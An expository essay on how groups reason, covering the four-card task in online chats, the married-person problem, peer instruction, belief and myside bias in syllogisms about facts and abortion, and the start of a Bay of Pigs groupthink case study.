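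The graded score detects partial insight better than the exact score, but it can also rise for reasons that have little to do with insight. Beaver gained a quarter of a point by switching from all four cards to the A alone on the basis of a bad argument. The exact score more reliably shows whether a group solved the problem.

Shao also counted how often groups ended in unanimity, and this result also depends on the counting method. The strictest count uses every member's last recorded answer, including those of members who went silent and never revised their first choice. By this count, 24% of the 100 groups were unanimous, 11% on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones. If we count only members who posted at least once, 57% of groups were unanimous. Of the 45 groups where everyone posted, 51% were unanimous.

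Only one of the 100 groups was unanimous before the chat, so nearly all of this agreement formed during it. Karadzhov and colleagues found that groups closer to consensus also tended to improve more (correlation 0.36). Still, a unanimous group under the strict count was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

### Varied first answers and requests for reasons

Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, looked for what the better chats had in common. Groups of three or more improved more than pairs did, but size no longer helped predict improvement once the researchers controlled for the number of different answers members started with. That number was a clear predictor (p = 0.001), while whether anyone started with the right answer was a weaker one (p = 0.079).

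A group with a solver has less room to improve on the graded score, because a member who starts with a perfect score can't gain anything. The outcome measured was that improvement, so the results don't show that a group needs variety more than it needs a solver. Karadzhov and colleagues repeated their analyses without the nine groups in which more than half the members had started with the right answer, and the results held. But most groups with a solver had only one or two solvers, and the repeated analyses still included those groups.

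They also studied "probing", remarks that invite discussion without adding anything new. Probes can ask what everyone chose, whether the group is settling on a particular answer, or what someone's reasons are. Chats with more requests for reasons covered more solutions (a correlation of 0.41). Questions about a particular answer had a weaker link (0.26), and remarks that only managed the conversation had none. Groups whose chats covered more solutions improved more (0.28). The 2023 paper had already found that groups that reached the answer without an initial solver spent more of their messages on probing and reasoning than groups that started with one.

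These links fit the idea that asking "why?" helps, but they don't show that it does. A longer chat has room for more questions and more solutions, and a group that is already doing well may ask more. When Karadzhov and colleagues tried to predict which groups would improve from the share of each kind of remark, they scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is also hard to tell which remark changes a mind. In *What makes you change your mind*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) marked 262 changes of mind in 50 of the chats and trained software to pick out the remark that caused each one, assuming that the cause was the last remark by somebody else. Their best model scored 0.25, against 0.18 for a crude baseline.

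Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DELICHESS*, also found an effect of varied starting points when online groups discussed chess puzzles with five possible moves each. The average quality of the moves rose after discussion, and it rose more in groups whose members' first choices had differed more in quality. But on one measure, scores rose in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114.

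### Language models in the members' places

Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. In July 2026, Shao, of Waseda University, tested whether groups of models would behave like the DeliData groups. For each person in the 100 groups, Shao gave one copy of a model that person's first answer, told it to defend the answer and reminded it of the answer on every turn. The copies then exchanged messages, though they could pass, and each gave a final answer. Without the assigned answers, the comparison would have meant little, because current models solve the puzzle far more often than people do.

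Shao ran the same DeepSeek model in chat mode and in reasoning mode. In the 45 groups where every human had posted, 51% of the human groups were unanimous, compared with 85% of the chat-mode groups and 96% of the reasoning-mode groups. The next table covers all 100 groups. Its first row uses the strictest count of human agreement, which makes the gap between people and models look larger than it is.

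| Groups | Unanimous | On the right cards | On wrong cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode | 86% | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | 96% | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, others' messages hidden | 31% | 26% | 5% |
| Reasoning mode, others' messages hidden | 91% | 91% | 0% |
| Chat mode, disguised cards | 80% | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised cards | 99% | 25% | 74% |

The rows with hidden messages come from a control that the human experiments lack, in which each member works on the problem again without hearing from the others. In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on exchanging messages. Doing so roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right cards and raised the share that agreed on wrong ones about sevenfold. In reasoning mode, the copies mostly dropped their assigned answers and found the right one separately. Discussion added little except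 some unanimous mistakes, since about 12% of the groups agreed on wrong cards when they could read one another's messages. A group can therefore be unanimous because its members influenced one another or because they solved the problem in the same way, and the final answers look alike in both cases.

The answer to the famous selection task may appear many times in a model's training data, so Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same. The reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on wrong cards. In Shao's preliminary test, however, current models that could answer freely did better than people even on a disguised version, so the result does not show that the model had only memorised the original answer. The wrong answers that Shao assigned probably contributed, and the wording may have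 too, because a rule about maples and lanterns is less natural than one about vowels.

No people solved the disguised version, so nobody knows whether human groups would also have done worse on it. Shao chose the comparison of 45 groups after seeing the results, and those groups were smaller than the rest, averaging 3.2 members against 4.4. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps. The models had to give a final answer, whereas people could leave without one. The models could also pass instead of speaking, but almost never did. Groups of a second model, Qwen3-14B, were unanimous 66% of the time and agreed on wrong cards more often than on right ones, but this test replayed the same 100 groups.

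On a question without a correct answer, the models erred in the opposite direction. Shao used language models to replay a classroom discussion in which 20 students in five groups considered the ethics of using AI in hiring. Students with and without job-hunting experience started far apart and moved close together as they talked. In two of the three versions of the replay, the models closed only about a third of that distance. The study had few students and ran each version only once, so it is only weak evidence that the error depends on the kind of question.

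## Whether arguments or confidence win: the married-person problem

A student who knows that E and 7 are the right cards has an argument, but she may also sound more certain than anyone else in the group. If the others adopt her answer, either could be the reason. If the reason is confidence, groups follow whoever seems surest, and they do well on puzzles only because people tend to be surer when they are right. Groups would then fail whenever the surest member was wrong, and the others would understand the puzzle no better after the discussion than before.

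Good evidence supports this explanation. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs solve problems ranging from mathematics to matters of judgment. On easy mathematical problems, the more confident partner was right in 24 pairs, and all 24 adopted that partner's answer. In another 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of them adopted the wrong answer. In some of those seven pairs, both partners may have been wrong. But Zarnoth and Sniezek also found that confidence predicted influence better on problems with a provable answer than on matters of judgment, the opposite of what we would expect if proof decided which answer a pair chose.

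Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, studied whether group members who knew the answer explained it. Correct minorities did so more often than correct majorities, probably because a majority can get its way without explaining. People who were right tended to be more confident, but once discussion began, confidence shaped the group's preferences more than correctness did. Some members who alone had the right answer but were unsure of it never mentioned it.

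The two explanations predict the same outcome for most groups, because the member who is right is often also the most confident. Their predictions differ when someone else is more confident. If confidence decides, the most confident members should also be the hardest to persuade, and a printed argument, with no confident speaker behind it, should persuade hardly anyone. If arguments decide, people who change their minds should later be able to solve a similar problem alone.

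### Paul, Linda and Patrick

Trouche and colleagues tested these predictions mainly with a problem from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they aren't told whether Linda is married. But she must be either married or unmarried, so we can try both cases.

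| If Linda is | Paul looking at Linda | Linda looking at Patrick | Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | Married at married | Married at unmarried | Yes, Linda is |
| Unmarried | Married at unmarried | Unmarried at unmarried | Yes, Paul is |

The answer is "yes", although we can't tell which married person is looking at an unmarried one. The problem is a good test of whether arguments or confidence win because few people choose the right answer, but the argument for it fits in a sentence and requires no special knowledge.

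### One printed argument

The first experiment used the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it. Forty-two students in Paris solved each problem and then read a short justification from an earlier participant, either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one. The experimenters had transcribed and printed the justifications so that readers couldn't hear a tone of voice. They had also chosen ones without phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students who were wrong switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right answer, while students who were right switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for the wrong one.

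The second experiment gave the Linda problem to 215 people online. After excluding those with unusual answers or reasons, Trouche and colleagues had 166 people who had wrongly chosen "cannot be determined" and 19 who had chosen "yes" for a sound reason. Each read one argument against their answer. Of the 166 who were wrong, 65 (39%) switched, and 62 of these then gave a sound justification. None of the 19 who were right switched. That is a small group, but none of the 25 people with the right answer in two follow-up experiments switched either.

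About a third of the people who were wrong chose the top of a nine-point scale, meaning they were as confident as they were about anything. Yet 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. People who thought highly of their own reasons were also more likely to switch than people who didn't (46% against 30%). That difference is only just statistically significant, and a smaller follow-up found one in the same direction that could have been chance. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument is so short that it gave some readers a sudden insight before they had time to look for objections.

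To check whether the argument merely sounded clever, Trouche and colleagues gave other people the same arguments but asked whether a married person was looking at another married person. If Linda is married, Paul is looking at a married person, and if she isn't, nobody is, so "cannot be determined" is now correct. Only one of the 26 people who had chosen that answer switched, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) in a matching test with the original question. The test was not very demanding, because the argument for "yes" plainly doesn't answer the new question, but it does show that readers checked whether the argument applied.

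The experimenters could also have accidentally picked an unusually persuasive argument, so they tested five others drawn at random from those that participants had written. Together, these persuaded 41 of 83 people (49%), and the original was the second least persuasive of the six.

In each of these experiments, about half or more of the people who were wrong kept their answers. They had read a single argument and could not ask questions about it. Those who switched had just been shown a sound justification, so their giving one a minute later is weak evidence that they understood it.

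### The same problem in groups

Ninety-eight students at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland answered the Linda problem alone, rated their confidence, and then discussed the problem in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. Each student then tried two new problems alone. The analysis covers 87 of the students, in 22 groups. The share who were right rose from 22% before discussion to 63% afterwards.

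All 11 groups that included a solver adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded the other members, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three of the 11 groups without a solver also found the right answer. "Truth wins" was therefore correct for 19 of these 22 groups, compared with half of the Nebraska groups whose first answers are known.

Trouche and colleagues left out of their count one group that had a solver but didn't answer "yes". Its members argued that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither married nor unmarried, which is a fair objection to the wording. Counting that group as a failure would make the score 11 out of 12.

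In seven of the 11 successful groups, a solver was also the most confident member, so either argument or confidence could explain the success. Only the other four can separate the two explanations, because their most confident member was wrong and still lost the argument. If we use members' ratings of their reasons instead, there are six such groups. These numbers are small, and the students gave their ratings before they talked, so a solver who began with modest confidence may have sounded much surer after explaining the answer twice.

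The new problems are better evidence, because students can't learn how to solve them from someone else's confidence. In one, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one. Does someone without a dog live just below someone with a dog? The reasoning is the same as in the Linda problem, and the answer is again "yes". The other, about market traders looking at each other, seems similar, but its answer can't be determined, so a student who had learned only to say "yes" would get it wrong. Thirty-four students (39%) solved both.

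Of the 55 students whose groups had agreed on the right answer, 31 solved both new problems. Trouche and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the convinced students had understood. But the 55 include the 19 who had solved the original problem alone. If all 19 also solved the new problems, only 12 of the 36 newly persuaded students did. The others may have followed the argument about Linda without seeing that it also applied to dogs, or may have gone along with the group.

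People in larger groups also seem to need the argument, not just the answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread when participants could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### Ten-year-olds and the stamp collector

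Children might find it harder than adults do to explain their reasoning, and might be more impressed by a confident classmate. Trouche and colleagues therefore gave 151 French ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems, each with a tempting wrong answer.

- Three birds circle a mountain in 30 minutes. How long do four birds take? (30 minutes, not 40.)
- Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right. How many books are there? (76, not 77.)
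- A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he made? (€20, not €10.)

Some classes had versions with the same structure but a different story.

| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups with a solver that succeeded | Groups without a solver that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
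| Books | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Stamp | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

In 12 discussions of the birds and books problems, the most confident child was not a solver, but the group still reached the right answer in 11 of them. The children also learned from one another. After an experimenter explained one problem to each class, 55% to 57% of the children solved a new version alone. Only 23% to 39% did so after a group discussion, but many groups had nobody who could explain the answer. Among children whose group included someone with the right answer, 44% to 63% solved the new version, which was not significantly different from the rate after the experimenter's explanation.

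On the stamp problem, by contrast, groups that included a solver failed in five of 13 cases, and the solvers' correctness predicted the result no better than confidence did. The psychologists Johnson and Torcivia had found much the same in 1967 with pairs of adults working on a similar problem about a horse trader.

Trouche and colleagues think that the children who solved the stamp problem could show why €20 was right but not why €10 was wrong. People get €10 by counting a €10 gain on the first sale, a €10 loss when the collector buys back for €80 the stamp he sold for €70, and a €10 gain on the second sale. But buying the stamp back isn't a loss, because he then has the stamp. The mistake is tempting because the same stamp changes hands each time. In an earlier study, the share of undergraduates giving the wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the problem used two different objects.

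They offer a similar explanation for a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, in which confident children persuaded their classmates of wrong answers to a physics problem. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the children probably hadn't learned. The children who were wrong may therefore have had the more sensible arguments, and may have persuaded their classmates with those arguments rather than with their confidence.

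Such explanations could be used to excuse any failure. Laughlin's conditions for a demonstrable answer require the other group members to know enough to recognise it. If we judge whether they knew enough by whether they accepted the answer, the claim that arguments win on demonstrable problems can never be false. The stamp explanation avoids this because it makes a new prediction, that children who have the right answer should have less trouble persuading their groups when the collector trades two different stamps. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the problem needs more testing.

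### When nobody in the group knows the answer

Both explanations depend on somebody starting with the right answer. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009) tested whether discussion also helps when nobody does. About 350 students in a genetics course at the University of Colorado answered questions in class with handheld clickers, first alone and then again after talking to their neighbours. After each question, they answered a second one alone, which covered the same concept with a different story. Bruff's (2009) commentary on the study gives the results for the 16 pairs of questions.

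| Questions | First question, alone | First question, after discussion | Second question, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 pairs | 52% | 68% | 73% |
| Difficult pairs | 16% | 32% | 54% |

Students improved on the second question, whereas they would be expected to do worse if they had only copied a confident neighbour. Of those who moved from a wrong answer to the right one during discussion, 77% also got the second question right.

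The difficult questions are the most informative. If 16% of students know the answer and form groups of three at random, about 41% of them will be in a group with somebody who knows. If students learned only from groupmates who already knew, no more than about 41% could have got the second question right, but 54% did. The limit rises to 50% with groups of four, so the argument depends on group size. It also ignores lucky guesses and assumes that the second question was no easier than the first.

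Even among students who got the first question wrong both before and after discussion, 44% got the second question right. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.*, concludes that they kept learning after the discussion. With four options, though, a quarter would be right by guessing. They had also thought about the concept twice by then, which might have helped them even without discussion. Bruff suggested a comparison group of students who would spend the same time working alone on the first question.

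*Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* reports a randomised comparison close to this one. Students either discussed their answers with a partner or explained them to themselves. Students who were wrong corrected themselves more often if their partner was right. If their partner was also wrong, they did about as well as the students who explained their answers to themselves. So two people who are both wrong can make progress by talking, but much of that progress may come from having to put their reasons into words. The same may be true of the Nebraska groups that solved the four-card problem without a solver.

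Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, found that students did better with peer discussion followed by the instructor's explanation than with either alone. The strongest students gained nothing from the explanation alone.

### Lazy advocates and strict judges

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber base their argumentative theory on a puzzle. If reasoning evolved to correct our intuitions, it is strange that it corrects them so badly and that we so often use it to make excuses for what we already believe.

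Their answer is that reasoning evolved for argument. In his paper on children, Mercier starts from the observation that speakers often gain by misleading others. Believing everything would harm listeners, so they learned to be wary, but a wary listener also rejects true and useful messages. Reasons solve this problem because the listener can check them without trusting the speaker. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of someone who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore a friend who tells her to take line B, but she will probably listen if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning.

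People are biased towards their own side even when choosing what to read. In one experiment, people guessed which of two paintings others would prefer, and then tended to choose reviews whose titles favoured the painting they had picked.

The theory also predicts that people will put little effort into their first arguments. Mercier imagines a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between two apartments. Martin wants the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers, and he points out that she only goes in twice a week. He could have prepared for her objection, but she might have raised any of a dozen others, so it is easier to wait and respond to the one she raises.

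Listeners have different interests from speakers. They need to be strict, because a bad argument could mislead them, but they also need to accept good arguments, or listening would be pointless. So when a group disagrees, each side looks for reasons for its own view and the other side checks them. Nobody checks the arguments when a person reasons alone or when everyone in the group already agrees. Mercier expects the members of a group that already agrees to accumulate unexamined arguments and become more extreme.

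In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber said that groups can also combine parts of a solution that different members hold, as Frank and Hal did in Nebraska.

### Objections to the theory

Nobody can observe how reasoning evolved. Mercier accepts that evolutionary stories will always be "speculative and incomplete", but says they can still be tested by what they predict about people today. But other theories make many of the same predictions. Wald and Smith argue in *Collectivized Intellectualism* that reasoning evolved to give individuals better beliefs when they reason together. They compare it to wolves hunting in packs, where each wolf hunts for its own food and gets more by hunting with others.

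Wald and Smith also expect people to be biased alone and to do better in groups, so the experiments with Linda and the stamps can't show which theory is right. They base their case on the idea that early humans probably had few occasions to persuade a distrustful listener and many to work something out together. This seems plausible for people who lived in small bands and knew whom to trust, but it is a guess about the distant past.

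The French researcher Jean-Louis Dessalles objected to the idea that argument evolved to improve people's beliefs. He argued that only the speaker or the listener would end up with better beliefs, so the other would have made an effort for nothing. Wald and Smith reply that a discussion can produce a belief better than any its members started with, so everyone can gain. People who contribute good reasons also gain a reputation for being wise and helpful.

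A more practical objection is that groups may need disagreement but not bias. Five fair-minded people who had reached different answers could also check one another, and might do it better than biased people. Maier's distinction between problem-solving and selling suggests this, as does Mercier's own condition that members share incentives.

Wald and Smith offer a partial defence of bias. Nobody has the time or memory to explore every side of a hard question, so a group works more efficiently if each member explores one side in depth and then shares the results. Other people also catch errors that a person misses in their own reasoning, just as engineers have independent computers repeat a calculation. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but a group could do that by assigning sides, and bias may only save it the effort of assigning them. Trouche and colleagues didn't compare biased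 groups with unbiased ones, so their results don't show whether bias helps.

The claim that people judge others' arguments fairly has better support, but mostly for arguments that amount to a proof, like the one about Linda. Few arguments about a subject like abortion are as conclusive. Trouche and colleagues note that many earlier studies found that prior beliefs influence how people judge evidence. Mercier's theory allows for this. Someone with a strong opinion who meets an inconclusive argument against it will look for counterarguments, and may end up more certain than before if the other person isn't there to answer them.

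## Logic exercises about everyday facts and about abortion

Debates about abortion rarely end in proof, but an argument about abortion can still be logically valid, which means that no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. It doesn't matter whether the premises are actually true or whether anyone likes the conclusion. Judging validity is therefore an intellective task, even when people disagree about the subject. The philosopher Alba Massolo and the psychologist Mariel Traversi, of Córdoba in Argentina, used exercises in judging validity to test whether groups still reach the provable answer when their members' beliefs conflict with it.

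One of their exercises has these three lines:

- Some mammals have wings.
- All animals with wings fly.
- Therefore, some mammals do not fly.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If bats were the only mammals and all winged animals flew, some mammals would have wings, but every mammal would fly. In our world the conclusion is true because of animals like cows, and neither premise is about them.

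Another exercise has the same form: some millionaires are bankers, all bankers have a lot of money, and therefore some millionaires don't have a lot of money. Massolo and Traversi report in *Razonamiento colaborativo en una tarea de evaluación de argumentos* that 90% of students working alone saw that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only 43% saw this in the exercise about winged mammals.

Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to accept or reject an argument according to whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that the bias was stronger for invalid arguments than for valid ones, and Massolo and Traversi (2023), in *Sesgo de creencia en silogismos*, found the same in Argentina. One explanation is that people who believe a conclusion look for one situation in which the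 premises and the conclusion are all true, and stop when they find it. For the winged mammals, the real world is such a situation. People who disbelieve the conclusion look for a situation that refutes the argument. If the argument is valid, no such situation exists, which limits how far disbelief can mislead them.

Myside bias is the tendency to accept an argument because it supports one's own side. It differs from belief bias in that it concerns values and attitudes rather than facts that people could check. Irving Janis studied this bias almost thirty years before he published *Groupthink*. *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity* (1943), which he wrote with Frick, reports that people who agreed with a conclusion mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments for it, and people who disagreed mostly erred by rejecting valid ones.

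*“My-side bias” makes it difficult for us to see the logic* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a newer experiment in which Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues gave 36 syllogisms to 387 people in Slovakia and Poland. People's attitudes to abortion modestly affected how well they judged the logic. The effect seemed larger among people with more pro-life attitudes and was larger among those who had studied logic.

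*The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* sets out conditions under which it is rational to give more weight to arguments for one's own side. For example, someone with good grounds for a belief may reasonably suspect that an argument against it has a false premise. That justification doesn't apply to these exercises, because the only question is whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true.

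### Gains on valid arguments only

Massolo and colleagues first gave eight factual exercises to 239 students. Half worked alone and half in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. The groups got 76% right and the individuals 71%. Another 115 students then answered alone, in groups, and alone again. Massolo and Traversi's 2025 paper seems to report results from the same 115 students, so the two papers would contain only two factual studies in total. The 2025 paper also includes 111 students who did exercises with the same logical forms but with conclusions for or against abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020.

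The table gives the share of correct answers in the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper gives the average for people working alone as 0.41 correct answers out of eight, which must be a misprint. In the abortion exercises, a "believable" conclusion was one that agreed with the student's own view.

| Type of argument | Facts, alone | Facts, in groups | Abortion, alone | Abortion, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
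| Valid, believable | 83% | 98% | 66% | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 63% | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| Invalid, believable | 51% | 44% | 62% | 75% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 88% | 83% | 77% | 65% |
| All | 71% | 78% | 67% | 77% |

In the exercises about everyday facts, the whole gain from working in groups came from valid arguments. The same is true of the abortion exercises if we average the two kinds of invalid argument. Students rejected about 70% of these both alone and in groups, because groups did better on one kind and worse on the other.

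In the study with 239 students, groups got 50% right on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while individuals got 61%. The analysis counted the 120 students in groups as 120 separate results, although the members of each group shared one answer, so the evidence that groups did worse is weaker than the published p-value of 0.014 suggests. In the study with 115 students, the drop from 51% to 44% could be due to chance.

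A group could also do better on valid arguments just by saying "it follows" more often. On facts, the groups accepted 20 percentage points more of the valid arguments than individuals did, but also 6 points more of the invalid ones. They were better than individuals at telling the two apart, but by less than the 20-point gain suggests. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses a related conclusion from an earlier study, that some supposed effects of belief on logical ability may come from analysing raw accuracy with standard methods. Both Argentine papers use these methods.

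When the students worked alone again, they got 76% right on the exercises about everyday facts and 73% on those about abortion, so they kept some of what the groups had gained. But they were judging the same eight arguments for the third time, and could have remembered their group's answers without remembering the reasons for them.

### Nineteen groups and the winged mammals

Of the 24 groups that discussed the winged mammals, 19 wrongly decided that the conclusion followed. All 24 groups had at least one member who had answered correctly alone. In eight groups the correct members were a majority, and seven of those eight still gave the wrong answer.

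Some of the members who answered correctly probably had no argument to offer, since the exercise has only two possible answers and a student can be right by guessing. Guessing correctly is much harder in the four-card problem. A student who did see the flaw was in an awkward position, because she had to ask the others to imagine a world where all mammals fly when everybody knew that some don't. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people look hardest for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they reject. Here nobody rejected the conclusion, so although the members might disagree about the logic, none of them had a motive to look for flaws.

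Massolo and colleagues suggest another reason why groups do badly on such arguments. If all the members are looking for a situation that supports the conclusion, a group is more likely than one person to find one. A group would also be more likely to find a refutation if it looked for one, but a believable conclusion doesn't prompt anyone to look. The Nebraska students had a similar difficulty with the four cards until somebody asked what would disprove the rule.

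Shared belief can't be the whole explanation, though. The conclusion about millionaires is absurd, and a majority in each of the 24 groups initially rejected it, but six groups ended up accepting it. On the two invalid exercises of the other form, groups did slightly better than individuals. The mammal and millionaire exercises share a form that may invite a bad argument that sounds good aloud, such as "if only some mammals have wings, the rest can't fly." That argument works only if "some" means "only some" and nothing flies without wings. This explanation is a guess, since there were only two exercises of each form, but if it is right, some groups exchanged reasons and accepted a bad one, as Narwhal's group did in the chat room.

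### When groups enlarge a bias

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used a scheme like Laughlin's to work out when groups should be more biased than their members. Suppose that 60% of people would accept a certain bad argument. A group of five that follows its simple majority will accept it 68% of the time, so the group is more biased than its members. If one correct member is always enough for the group to reject the argument, the group accepts it only when all five do, which happens 8% of the time. If only 40% of people would accept the argument, a group that follows its majority will accept it 32% of the time.

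Kerr and colleagues found no general answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased. Groups that follow a majority tend to enlarge a bias that most members share. Groups in which the correct answer has an advantage tend to reduce bias, unless nearly everyone starts out wrong. But the answer has this advantage because members can recognise it as correct by standards they share, and Kerr and colleagues point out that those standards may be bad. Galileo's inquisitors took it as settled that everything revolved around the earth, so the moons he could show them circling Jupiter did not persuade them.

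Something like this seems to have happened with the mammals. The table covers groups of five that had split three to two before they talked.

| Exercises | A correct pair persuaded the other three | A wrong pair persuaded the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Winged mammals | 2 of 7 groups | 5 of 6 groups |
| The other seven | 12 of 16 groups | 3 of 25 groups |

On seven exercises it helped a great deal to be right. On the eighth it helped to have the believable answer.

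Evidence from other tasks suggests that groups do worse when their members start with the same error. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), the bias that group members shared in the first round was the clearest predictor of poor results, even after allowing for each person's own bias.

### Did the truth win on facts and the majority on abortion?

Massolo and Traversi conclude that the truth-wins scheme best described the groups that discussed facts, and the majority scheme best described those that discussed abortion. Under truth wins, one correct member is enough for the group to answer correctly. For facts, they report that truth wins fitted 79% of the 192 group answers, truth-supported wins 77% and the majority scheme 69%.

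These figures are close, and truth wins could hardly have come second. The group tallies reproduce the first two percentages if we count the correct group answers that began with at least one correct member, and then those that began with at least two. Any answer in the second count is also in the first. Since somebody was right at the start in all but one of the 192 cases, the 79% is really just the groups' success rate. (The tallies contain 151 correct answers, one more than the paper's text gives.)

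A fairer count would also credit a scheme when it predicts a wrong answer and the group gives one. On that count, the truth-supported-wins scheme fits 157 of the 192 answers (82%) and the truth-wins scheme fits 152 (79%). A simple majority fits 143 of the 179 cases that had one (80%). The most direct test of truth-wins is the 11 cases in which exactly one member was right. The group reached the correct answer in three of them (27%). Seven of the 11 were about the winged mammals, so the low figure mostly reflects one exercise, but it is far from what Trouche and colleagues found with the Linda problem, where a single student persuaded a unanimous group five times.

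For abortion, the reported fits are 48% for the majority scheme and 21% for truth wins, but these are shares of the 153 correct group answers, while the factual figures are shares of all answers. The rule for counting a fit must also have changed. In 148 of the 153 correct answers, at least one member had been right beforehand, so by the factual rule truth wins would fit 148 of all 200 answers, or 74%. That is close to the 79% for facts, so the contrast between the two tasks comes largely from the counting. When exactly one member was right, the group answered correctly in 7 of 17 cases (41%), a higher share than on facts, though both numbers are small.

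Massolo and Traversi suggest that students discussing abortion may have tried to persuade one another of their position instead of the right answer about the logic, but they call this highly speculative. Their own results are evidence against it. Working alone, students accepted 52% of the arguments for their own side and 44% of those for the other side. In groups they accepted 59% and 55%, which cut the gap from eight points to about four. Groups were stricter than individuals with bad arguments for the side most members favoured and more lenient with bad arguments against it. In an earlier summary of the same study, in *Sesgos cognitivos*, Massolo and Traversi (2024) also concluded that discussion reduced myside bias. In the exercises about everyday facts, the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions was much wider, at 29 points for students alone and 25 for groups.

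### Groups divided down the middle

The abortion study could not show much about the effect of a majority's politics, because 92% of the students supported abortion and 17 of the 25 groups had no opponent of it, so nearly every group had the same political majority. Researchers can separate the effect of a majority's view on abortion from the effect of its view of the logic only if some groups mostly support abortion, some mostly oppose it, and some are evenly split.

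They could put two supporters and two opponents in each group of four and compare these with groups of four in which everyone agreed. Keeping the size constant would also address a reviewer's concern that, in the factual study, groups with an odd number of members could settle a disagreement by voting, while groups with an even number might not be able to.

If members mainly defend their side, the like-minded groups should accept bad arguments for their own position, and the divided groups should get stuck or split by side. If members follow reasons, the divided groups should do best on the invalid arguments, because two members would want each conclusion to be false and look for a counterexample, while the other two would want it to be true and check whether the counterexample worked. A student with the right answer should also persuade opponents about as often as allies.

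This assumes that each side can catch the other's mistakes. UnHerd (2019) reports a study, co-written by the psychologist Brian Nosek, in which people on the left and on the right had about equal trouble judging logic that went against their politics. The Slovak and Polish results were less even, so the experiment would need equally difficult arguments for both sides and some on neutral subjects to measure skill at logic alone. The outcome may also depend on how partisan the members are. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Baccini and colleagues (2023) found that whether myside bias helps or hinders a group depends on how strong it is, and that small groups are more likely to reach the truth than large ones.

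## Kennedy's advisers and the two Cuban decisions

Janis developed his idea of groupthink from government decisions, where no one can prove who was right or rerun the meeting. His two best-known cases are from John F. Kennedy's presidency. In April 1961, Kennedy let the CIA land a brigade of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it in three days. In October 1962, Kennedy and largely the same advisers got Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba without a war. Janis thought the advisers sought agreement in 1961 but weighed reasons in 1962 because Kennedy had changed how they worked.

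### How the landing won approval

The CIA had developed the plan during 1960, under President Eisenhower. The original plan was to slip guerrillas into Cuba, but as the teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* explains, Cuba had no organised underground for them to join. By early February 1961 the plan was for a brigade that the CIA was training in Guatemala to land near the port of Trinidad.

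The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* records officials' doubts from the start. On 27 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warned that the plan did not assure success and that nobody had worked out what to do if it proved inadequate. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared grave political damage throughout the Americas. Kennedy asked for a reassessment, the first of several. According to a chronology reproduced by the Amark Foundation, he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, twice in three days whether the departments had settled their differences. An aide told officials that anyone who still disagreed should come and argue in front of the president. At the White House on 18 February, Rusk argued against the plan and Richard Bissell, the CIA official behind it, defended it.

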